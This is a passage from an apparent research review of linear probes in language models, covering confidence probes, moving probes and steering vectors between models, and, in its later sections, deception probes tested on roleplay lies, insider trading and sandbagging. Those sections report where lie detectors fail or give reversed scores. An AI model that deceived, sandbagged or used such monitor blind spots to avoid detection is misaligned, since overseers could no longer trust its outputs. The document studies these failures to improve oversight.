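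Sadeghi and Becker also compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token. On questions where the model's default answer was wrong or an abstention, the probe, read before the answer, was better than entropy in all three models at identifying which questions had a correct answer among the samples. When abstentions were excluded, the probe was still better in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. It was no better than entropy in any model at separating uncertain from confident errors, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for entropy.

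Entropy had an advantage in that last comparison because Sadeghi and Becker defined uncertain and confident errors by how much the sampled answers varied, which is close to what entropy measures. They had trained the probe on a different distinction. The result is stronger evidence that the probe and the output distribution measure different things than that the probe is bad.

The last experiment used the probe as a gate, steering the model only on questions the probe flagged as likely to have no correct answer. The researchers decided beforehand that, compared with steering on every question, the gate should keep at least 80% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors and cause at most half as many unwanted abstentions on correct answers. Only Qwen met both criteria. In Llama, the gate protected correct answers but lost too many of the added abstentions on uncertain errors. In Gemma, steering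 without the gate caused abstentions on only five of 644 correct answers, and the gate reduced this to four, so Gemma's failure depends on a question or two.

An entropy gate passed in Llama but failed in Qwen and Gemma. For the same loss of correct answers, gating with the probe kept more of the benefit than steering every question in all three models. It kept 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. These results don't show that Qwen has a special ability to detect its own ignorance, because the effect appears in every model, and its size varies enough that some models can pass a fixed threshold while others fail.

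### Do confidence probes only read recall?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) claims in its subtitle that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. On this view, a confidence probe detects whether the model is recalling familiar facts, and it predicts correctness only because models usually answer correctly about familiar subjects.

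Familiarity alone could produce scores as high as those on TriviaQA. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about famous people and 500 about obscure people, getting 80% of the first group and 20% of the second right. A probe that detects only fame gives every question about a famous person the same high score and every question about an obscure person the same low one. A randomly chosen correct answer then scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80, even though the probe can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

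Examples from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit this account. When Mistral 7B was asked for birth years, its correct answers about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. A wrong answer that put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late also scored among the highest, while a few correct answers about less famous people had very low scores. The failure on GSM8K also fits, because solving a word problem depends little on how familiar its subject is.

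The PopQA results suggest the same. The probe flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. Confident errors therefore look more like questions the model can answer, as one would expect if the model had recalled a wrong fact and the probe detected the recall. This would limit the probe's practical value, because entropy and repeated sampling are also likely to miss confident errors.

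Some evidence is harder to explain by familiarity with the question. Armstrong and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question was equally familiar for every option. Their direction also outperformed log-probabilities in all three families. Log-probabilities should capture much of how strongly an answer is associated with the question, so that association is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. Kale's probes improved once the model had answered, so they must have used more than the question.

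However, Armstrong's direction failed on answers that a model had generated itself. Using it to choose between five generated answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. Armstrong attributes the failure to format, because the generated answers were longer than the short options in the training data. It is also possible that the model treated all five answers as plausible and that the direction could not distinguish correct recollections from incorrect ones.

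The recall objection therefore explains the results of probes on the question alone fairly well, but those of probes on question-answer pairs less well. A direct test would compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar subjects, which PopQA allows because it records each subject's popularity. If a probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5 among subjects of similar popularity, familiarity would account for nearly all of its success.

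### Differences between models and between datasets

In a rough comparison of the scores in *No Answer Needed*, the trivia probe's AUROC depended more on the dataset than on the model. It varied by 0.08 to 0.18 across the six models on a given dataset, and by 0.26 to 0.38 across the six datasets for a given model. Testing a confidence probe on a new kind of question would therefore reveal more about whether it generalizes than testing it on a new model family. The comparison doesn't include Gemma, but on PopQA the probes in Gemma-3-12B behaved much like those in Llama.

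The datasets' order of difficulty was also fairly stable across models. GSM8K was the hardest in five of the six models, and Olympic medals in the sixth. The trivia direction always performed well above chance on factual questions other than medals. Its limits are therefore among the better replicated findings about confidence probes, even though each model supplied its own labels.

Stated confidence depends much more on the model. On simple arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.499 in the DeepSeek model and 0.913 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six datasets, which would happen if the model gave nearly the same number every time. In Kale's study, which used a different prompt, the instruction-tuned version of that model reached 0.59 on factual questions when it stated its confidence before answering. Claims that probes are more informative than stated confidence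 therefore need to be checked separately in each model, and the result can depend on the prompt as well as the probe.

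## Carrying a probe from one model to another

In most of the studies described so far, researchers refitted the probe in each model. Refitting on labelled examples from the new model can produce a probe that detects a different feature, as happened with Birch's truth probe. A carried probe gets no labelled examples from the new model, so it can work there only if that model encodes what the probe detects, and in a form that a map fitted on neutral text can find.

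Carrying a probe from one model to another is the strictest available test of whether the models share a direction, but it doesn't show what that direction represents. If a truth probe actually detects cautious wording, and the second model also encodes cautious wording, the probe will still transfer.

### Why probes and steering directions move differently

Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B for the same text. The forward map predicts B's activations from A's:

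h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

A researcher chooses the matrix M_AB and the offset b_AB to minimize the squared prediction error over the neutral texts, usually with a penalty on large entries (ridge regression). The researcher fits the reverse map, h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA, separately rather than inverting the forward map, which has no inverse when the two models' activations differ in length.

A steering direction δ is a change in the activations. If A's activations move from h_A to h_A + δ, the prediction for B moves by:

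(M_AB(h_A + δ) + b_AB) − (M_AB h_A + b_AB) = M_AB δ

The offset cancels, so a steering direction moves by the forward map.

A probe turns activations into a score. In model B only h_B is available, so the researcher has to estimate A's activations from it before applying A's probe w_A:

w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(M_BA h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀ w_A)·h_B + w_A·b_BA

The last term is the same for every text, so it can't affect the AUROC. The carried probe is therefore M_BAᵀ w_A, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map.

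The two rules can give very different results, even in two dimensions. Let the reverse map be diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and let the forward map be diag(0.5, 2). The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) in model B when carried over as a probe, and (0.5, 2) when carried over as a steering direction. The cosine between these results is only 0.47.

| Text | Activations in A | Score in A | Activations in B | Score in B with (2, 0.5) | Score in B with (0.5, 2) |
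|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 4 | (0.5, 6) | 4 | 12.25 |

The correctly carried probe reproduces A's scores exactly. Carrying it with the forward map instead reverses the order of the two texts, with the second scoring far above the first.

The opposite mistake, converting a steering vector with the rule for probe weights, distorts the steering. Adding (1, 1) to the first text in A gives (5, 2), which corresponds to (2.5, 4) in B, so the correct change in B is (0.5, 2). The rule for probe weights would give (2, 0.5) instead. Adding that in B corresponds to a change of (4, 0.25) in A, which is 16 times as strong along the first coordinate as along the second, when the two should be equal.

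Probes and steering directions move between models by different rules because the maps stretch some directions and shrink others. If two models differed only by a rotation, the transpose of the reverse map would equal the forward map, and the two rules would be the same.

### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker carried both kinds of direction between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia articles. They used each sentence once in full and once cut in half at a word boundary, so that the last token fell on the same word in every model. They tested two concepts, truthfulness (with TruthfulQA answers) and sentiment (with Yelp reviews), on all six ordered pairs of models, for a total of 12 comparisons.

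The probe score was the amount by which the carried probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5, divided by the same amount for the target model's own probe. The steering score was the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the target's own, with both disturbing unrelated text equally. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

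They later did the same with the "unknown" direction from their PopQA experiment, and measured steering by how many more abstentions it produced on uncertain errors. The table shows how much of the target's own performance each carried direction kept.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | "Unknown", probe | "Unknown", steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
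| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% | 92% | 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 96% | 79% |

Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance on truthfulness and sentiment. Carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. This was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the exception was sentiment carried from Llama to Qwen. For "unknown", probes kept 89% to 96% and steering directions kept 30% to 79%.

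The "unknown" labels came from each model's own answers, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. A probe trained on Llama's successes and failures still predicted Qwen's with an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.945 for Qwen's own probe. One simple explanation is that all three models encode how familiar a question's subject is.

Tests with the wrong rule confirmed that the distinction matters. Probes moved into Gemma by the forward map kept between −10% and 17% of the target's performance, where a negative figure means an AUROC below 0.5. Mean differences moved out of Gemma by the probe rule had almost no steering effect or a slightly reversed one. The wrong rule did less damage between Llama and Qwen, so a researcher who tried only those two models could easily miss the mistake. Probes moved between them by the forward map still kept 62% to 86% of the target's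 performance.

The researchers also tried a map that can rotate activations but not stretch them, so both rules give the same vector. On truthfulness, it carried probes about as well as the ordinary maps in all six pairs. On sentiment, it did slightly better in four pairs but clearly worse in the two that mapped into Gemma, where probes kept 57% and 76%. They didn't test steering with this map.

### How much better probes transfer

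Sadeghi and Becker's results are mostly inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance. They counted keeping at least 80% as strong sharing and keeping less than 50% as weak sharing. Only the truthfulness comparison from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing of the probe and weak sharing of the steering direction. Two sentiment comparisons, both into Qwen, showed strong sharing of the probe and the steering direction. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds.

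The 12 comparisons are also far from independent. Each model appears in eight of them, so a peculiarity of Gemma's activations affects two thirds of the results.

Part of the probes' advantage comes from the scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe close to the maximum can separate the classes much less well and lose little AUROC. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the separation between the classes in standard deviations is:

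d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. If a probe lost a third of that, its d′ would be 1.77 and its AUROC about 0.895, so it would still keep 84% of its AUROC above chance. On the d′ scale, carried probes kept 65% to 79% on truthfulness and sentiment. In nine of 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness, this was still more than the share of the steering effect that was kept. For "unknown", where the target probes were further from the maximum, carried probes kept 82% to 92%, more than steering in every pair. The comparison is only approximate even on this scale, because the probe ratio measures the separation of labelled texts and the steering ratio measures a change in output.

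Errors in the maps may cause some of the steering loss. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in B's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. A poor map probably harms steering more than probing, because probing requires an accurate estimate of only A's score, while steering requires the map to get a whole displacement right.

If this were the main cause, steering should transfer best where the map fits best. But for truthfulness, steering transferred worst into Gemma, where the maps explained the most variance (about 25%), and best from Gemma to Qwen, where the map explained the least (13%). However, explained variance gives most weight to the dimensions that vary most, which may have little to do with truthfulness, so these figures don't rule out the maps as a cause.

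The cross-model experiments also used only one layer per model. In each model, truthfulness and sentiment probes worked nearly as well in most later layers, but the steering effect for truthfulness almost vanished towards the final layers. Steering transfer could therefore be quite different at another layer.

### The best probe is not the best steering direction

The comparison between models also used different vectors for the two roles: the best probe for detection and the mean difference for steering. Sadeghi and Becker had good reason to do this. Inside each model, they tested a continuous range of directions:

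w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the formula for linear discriminant analysis with λI added, where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, it reduces to the plain mean difference.

Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that, which gives a direction much closer to the plain mean difference. In a sweep over ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best λ was higher for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

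A good probe has to compensate for unrelated variation between texts, but this variation matters less for steering, which acts on one text at a time. In an extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, yet adding it shifted the model's answers about as much as the same method did in Qwen. How well the mean difference detects truth depends on the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *The Geometry of Truth* found the mean difference worse than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B but comparable in the 13B and 70B models.

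The loss from using one direction for both probing and steering varied by concept. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance, which was at or near the best probe in every model, had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the direction at the average variance had 22% to 54% of the effect when probing and steering used the same short prompts. The best sentiment probe seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference when probing used full reviews and steering used short prompts, but much of that result came from the mismatch in texts.

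A second comparison by Sadeghi and Becker complicates the claim that models agree more on how to detect a concept than on how to steer it. They repeated the transfer test using the same λ for probing and steering, set to ten times the average variance. Probes still kept about 80% to 100% of their performance. Steering kept 63% to 85% of its effect on sentiment. On truthfulness, three model pairs kept nearly all of the target's steering effect and three kept 40% to 50%. Some of the original gap therefore came from steering with the mean difference, rather than from steering in general.

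A carried direction can also steer well without resembling the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, but kept 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies along dimensions unrelated to sentiment, and the carried directions point away from those and towards the dimensions that affect sentiment. A researcher who compared only the cosines would have concluded that the models share no sentiment direction.

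### Earlier transfers of probes and steering vectors

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two rules between models of different sizes in one family. They trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each approximately undoes the other, whereas Sadeghi and Becker fitted them separately. They also moved sparse autoencoders between models. These break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With an autoencoder from one model, they could build a probe in another from the same few features.

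One experiment tested whether directions that make Gemma-2-2B reply in a different European language still work when carried into Gemma-2-9B. For some languages the carried direction worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked. An average over languages would hide this split, and averages over concepts could hide similar ones. Success within a family is also weaker evidence than success between families, because the models share a tokenizer and much of their training.

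Two other projects used linear maps and autoencoders to carry steering vectors between model sizes and across families: Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, and Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Both teams judged a vector by the behaviour it produced in the second model. Their results show whether steering can transfer, but not whether probes transfer better than steering vectors. Chen and colleagues transferred both, but used different pairs of models for each, so their results cannot settle that question either.

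*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses least squares to fit a map between two models' unembedding vectors, rather than their activations on text. A model uses its unembedding vectors to turn its final activations into a score for each token. In most cases, steering vectors carried by this map had effects similar to the originals, even between models whose activations had different numbers of dimensions. The transfer worked when the two sets of unembedding vectors had similar geometric orientations, so a failed transfer with such a map would not show that two models lack a shared direction.

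Like Sadeghi and Becker's results, the steering results suggest that transfer between models is often possible but uneven. The evidence that truth probes transfer between families comes mainly from Sadeghi and Becker's three models and one dataset. They did not check whether the transferred truthfulness probes work on other truthfulness data. Armstrong and colleagues found a TruthfulQA direction that seemed to separate calibrated answers from overconfident ones, which gives some reason to doubt that the probes would. A better test of a shared truth direction would be to train a probe on both affirmative and negated statements, carry it to another model, and test it there on negated statements about a new topic.

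### The arrangement of truth directions in 14 small models

Vicidomini compared the arrangement of truth directions in 14 small models without carrying probes from one model to another or building a map between models. He used directions for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. In each model he took the cosine between each pair of directions, 528 in all, and then correlated these cosines between models.

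Vicidomini's average agreement of 0.798 is corrected for noise, because repeating the procedure on new samples of facts gives slightly different cosines even in the same model. If one model's cosines correlate at 0.80 between samples and another's at 0.90, the two models should agree at no more than √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85. He divided the observed agreement for each pair of models by that pair's ceiling. Given the reliabilities he reports, the uncorrected average must be roughly 0.7. He also left out kinds of fact on which either model's own direction performed poorly, so the figure applies to facts that both models encode reasonably well.

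Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 between them, so most of the arrangement is common to all the families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs are pairs of Qwen2.5 models, however, so the higher agreement within families may reflect Qwen more than families in general.

The shared arrangement does not seem to come directly from the wording of the sentences. In an early layer, agreement between models averaged only 0.027. (A further check on the initial token vectors adds little: every sentence ended in the same full stop, so those vectors could not differ between true and false sentences.)

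In Vicidomini's earlier runs, the signs of the directions were unstable. His method finds the line along which true and false statements differ most, but not which end of the line is true. At first he chose the true end separately for each kind of fact, and the choice was essentially random when a model barely knew the facts. With eight kinds of fact in a Qwen model, three of six new samples gave signed cosines that correlated negatively with the original ones. In another run, a single reversed direction, for country of origin, made the agreement between families statistically insignificant.

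A wrong sign would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, which would be a serious defect in a probe. The final version uses more kinds of fact, fewer sentences for each, and a sign rule based on how all the directions in a model relate to one another. Vicidomini reports no similar reversals with this version. The instability therefore came from the measurement and is not evidence that the models differ in which side is true. A mean difference or logistic probe avoids the problem because its labels fix the sign.

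The arrangement was more stable than the overall truth direction. Removing each sentence's final full stop rotated the overall direction by more than 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.474), but the two arrangements still correlated at 0.775. In the terms used for Alder and Birch, this is good evidence for "same geometry". It doesn't establish "transfer", because two models could arrange their directions similarly even if no map fitted on neutral text would align them.

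### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a general reason why probes might transfer. They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As vision models and language models get larger, they say, the two kinds measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways.

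The main evidence comes from comparing items' nearest neighbours in different models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues count two models as aligned if they place the same items close together. For example, if a picture of a dog in one model and its caption in another have four of their ten nearest neighbours in common, the overlap is 0.4. The measure ignores the direction in which items lie, so it applies even to models that cannot take the same input.

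*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". How strong this claim is depends on which transforms are allowed. It is demanding if the transform can only rotate, shift and rescale, but almost any two models would satisfy it if the transform could be arbitrarily complicated.

Several papers dispute the evidence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models are more aligned only on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the measurements on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their result to mean that some of the apparent alignment may be chance correlation.

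Carried probes avoid part of this difficulty because they have a clear chance level. The truthfulness and sentiment probes did far better than chance in every pair. Maps that only rotate worked nearly as well for most pairs, which supports a fairly strong version of the hypothesis. Agreement between models may even extend to the coordinate axes themselves, which a rotation would change. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the axes of 12 models from six families matched other models' representations better than randomly rotated axes did, though well short of the best achievable match.

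The evidence for convergence, the claim that agreement grows as models improve, is weaker. Sadeghi and Becker's models are all of similar size, so they offer little test of it. Vicidomini's results cover several sizes but show no steady trend. The average agreement with all other models was 0.799 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.762 for the 1.5B model and 0.855 for the 3B model. In IBM's Granite family, the smaller model agreed slightly better with the rest than the larger one did. These models are small, so the trend could still appear at larger sizes.

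Nor would convergence guarantee a shared truth direction. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the Platonic account, describes what the shared model would contain according to Huh and colleagues. The dot product of two events' representations would match their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

This is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict, as "Paris" and "France" do. Two models that converged on exactly this structure would share the word association that misleads truth probes trained only on affirmative statements, so a probe for that association should transfer very well between them.

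Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a signal occurs both for horses and for cows seen in the dark, it could stand for "horse" or for "horse or dimly seen cow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that comparing how representations vary together, as Huh and colleagues do, cannot show which reading is right. Carrying a probe to another model also cannot show whether it tracks truth or association when the two coincide in the test data.

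Shared training data could also produce the agreement without any convergence on reality. Developers train open-weight models largely on public web text, so the training sets of different families probably share many documents. Carrying probes between models trained on separate collections of text would help distinguish these explanations.

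## Deception probes in two or more model families

A truth probe should mark false sentences. A deception probe should mark a model saying what it doesn't believe, whether or not the sentence is false. The two come apart whenever the model is mistaken. The capital of Australia is Canberra, so a model naming the capital can be in any of these positions:

| The model believes | The model says | False sentence? | Deception? |
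|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | No | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false. The term covers both cases of deception in the table and doesn't require intent to mislead, which is harder to establish. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief: the fact is stated in the conversation, the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model must have learned the fact in training.

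Most studies obtain deceptive replies by instructing a model to lie. A probe trained on such replies could detect the false sentence or the instruction instead of the deception. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes do poorly on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so they cannot replace deception probes.

### Apollo Research's probe on Llama-3.3-70B

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and reimplement the method in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training texts are short factual statements, each following an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The method cuts the last five words from each statement, presumably so that the probe must rely on the instruction rather than on how the statement ends. It then fits a linear probe to the last five remaining tokens at one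 layer (layer 22 of 80 in Apollo's case). It scores a new reply by averaging the probe's scores over all the reply's tokens.

Apollo tested the probe on replies the 70B model had written itself. Three of the datasets were roleplay (203 deceptive dialogues and 84 honest ones), insider trading (91 and 80) and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test (420 and 512). The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, so the probe seemed to generalize from instructed lies about simple facts to quite different kinds of deception.

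Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each reply by the average score of its tokens. With a cut-off based on whole replies, the detection rate on roleplay fell from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROCs stayed the same.

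### Reversed scores in five Llama and Gemma models

In 2026 an independent researcher used Apollo's three datasets to test whether a probe for one kind of deception detects the others. The researcher refitted logistic probes in three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B) and two Gemma-2 models (2B and 9B), at the same relative depth as Apollo's layer. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the training dataset, and 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset.

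Probes trained on roleplay gave reversed scores on sandbagging in every model:

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging | AUROC with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain the reversal. An AUROC of 0.157 means that a deceptive reply outscores an honest one in only about 16% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, a cut-off that flags 5% of the honest sandbagging replies would flag only about 0.1% of the deceptive ones. Someone using the detector would investigate honest replies and treat the deceptive ones as especially trustworthy.

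Flipping the probe's sign, the repair that the right-hand column may suggest, would also reverse its scores on roleplay. The 8B model's roleplay probe scored 0.94 on held-out roleplay and would score 0.06 after the flip. Choosing the right sign for each reply would require first identifying the kind of deception. A researcher needs labelled examples of a new kind of reply to learn that the sign is wrong on it, and could use those examples to train a new probe instead. Probes trained on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on held-out sandbagging, far better than any flipped probe.

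These results don't contradict Apollo's, because the training data were different and the models much smaller. The small models also read replies written by Llama-3.3-70B instead of writing their own, so the labels record whether the larger model was deceptive. A 1B model may not have known the answers that the larger model was withholding, so its near-perfect sandbagging scores probably come from something in the text or the prompt. The roleplay replies are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions, so a feature of style or format could easily correlate with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

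The reversal is evidence for "same generalization", one of the five meanings of "it replicates", because the probes fail on the same new dataset in the same direction. But every model processed the same text, so the agreement between families may reflect the two datasets more than how Llama and Gemma represent deception.

### Four sizes of Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using replies that each model wrote itself. He used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive replies. In the first, the model answered factual questions under instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. The second used roleplay. In the third, adapted from the MASK benchmark, the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. He fitted logistic probes to the last token of each reply.

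Deception probes often report AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, and Kumar's reached at least 0.998 on instructed falsehoods at every size. Transfer between datasets was much worse:

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehood → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed falsehood → belief contradiction | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
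| Roleplay → instructed falsehood | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay → belief contradiction | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction → instructed falsehood | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradiction → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Probes also reverse here, but whether a given probe reverses varies between models even within the Gemma family. A probe trained on instructed falsehoods reverses on belief contradictions in three sizes but works moderately well in the 12B model. A roleplay probe works on belief contradictions in the two smaller models but reverses in the largest. Researchers therefore can't use results from one Gemma model to predict the direction of a probe's scores in another.

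Kumar checked whether the probes failed because the best layer differs between datasets. In the 12B and 27B models, retraining at the target dataset's best layer didn't improve the average, and he concludes that the directions themselves differ. But his starting averages for this check are 0.711 and 0.602, while the table above gives about 0.58 and 0.42 for the same models, so the check needs repeating.

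He also had the models reply in eight styles, such as pirate talk, formal prose and sarcasm. Probes trained on plain instructed falsehoods had an average AUROC across these styles of 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B, 0.609 in the 12B and 0.485 in the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues the probe relied on. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B.

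Most of the 27B model's recovery came with the change of layer rather than with varied training data. The collapse to 0.485 was at layer 27 and the recovery was at layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain replies already averaged about 0.92 across the styles. The two layers looked equally good on clean data but gave very different results on new styles. A comparison between families could easily mistake such a difference between layers for a difference between models.

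Kumar's most important result may be a check on his labels. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had not followed the instruction to lie. In the 4B and 27B models, the probe scored these replies as deceptive just as reliably as the lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It therefore detects that the model is working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model says something false. This could still help catch bad instructions, but it isn't the property in the table about Canberra.

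### Four hypotheses about how deception is encoded

Kumar used the same data to test four accounts of what a deception probe detects. Deception could lie along a single direction shared by all kinds of lie, or occupy a subspace of several directions. It could also form a cone, in which a direction represents deception but its opposite doesn't represent honesty. Or the probe could be detecting the entropy of the next-token predictions decoded from the probed layer, if lying makes those predictions less certain.

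Entropy was the least supported explanation. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied. Removing everything that correlated with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because a probe restricted to the direction of greatest variance scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one using the top five directions scored 0.91 to 0.99. This is weak evidence, because any linear probe scores texts along a single direction, and his full probes reached 0.998. The comparison shows only that the direction of greatest variance isn't the one that best separates the two classes. The failures of transfer are better evidence that the three kinds of deception don't all share one direction.

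Kumar calls the subspace account weakly supported and the cone account inconclusive, because no direction in the differences between honest and deceptive activations stood out from chance. The test compared the real differences with copies in which randomly chosen differences had their signs reversed. As described, it could hardly have detected such a direction, so it leaves both accounts open. Reversing signs leaves the variance nearly unchanged, because a vector and its negative have the same squared length along any direction. Subtracting the average, as this kind of analysis usually does, can only make the real variance look smaller by comparison. Consistent with this, the ratios of real to sign-reversed variance that Kumar reports for the 4B and 27B models are all between 0.80 and 1.00.

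Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another. In Llama and Qwen models, this yielded from 20 directions in a Qwen 3B model to nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and a 7B DeepSeek model. Their probes were at chance in 1.5B models, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7B and exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason. Kumar's probe, however, reached 0.999 in a 1B model. How well probes appear to work on small models thus depends on how the researchers produced the deceptive text.

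### Apollo's recipe in 31 open-weight models

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, refitted Apollo's probe in 31 models from nine developers. They tested each model on trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying through pressure, roleplay or direct instruction. They also trained a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied. Both methods could use a small neural network where it did better than a linear probe.

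The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Chance is 0.5.

| Models | Apollo's recipe | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (5) | 0.64–0.87 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 (6) | 0.84–0.95 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gemma 3 (2) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Gemma 4 (4) | 0.79–0.95 | 0.68–0.82 |
| GLM (5) | 0.85–0.95 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.73–0.78 |
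| MiniMax (2) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.74–0.84 |
| gpt-oss (2) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.72–0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.83–0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
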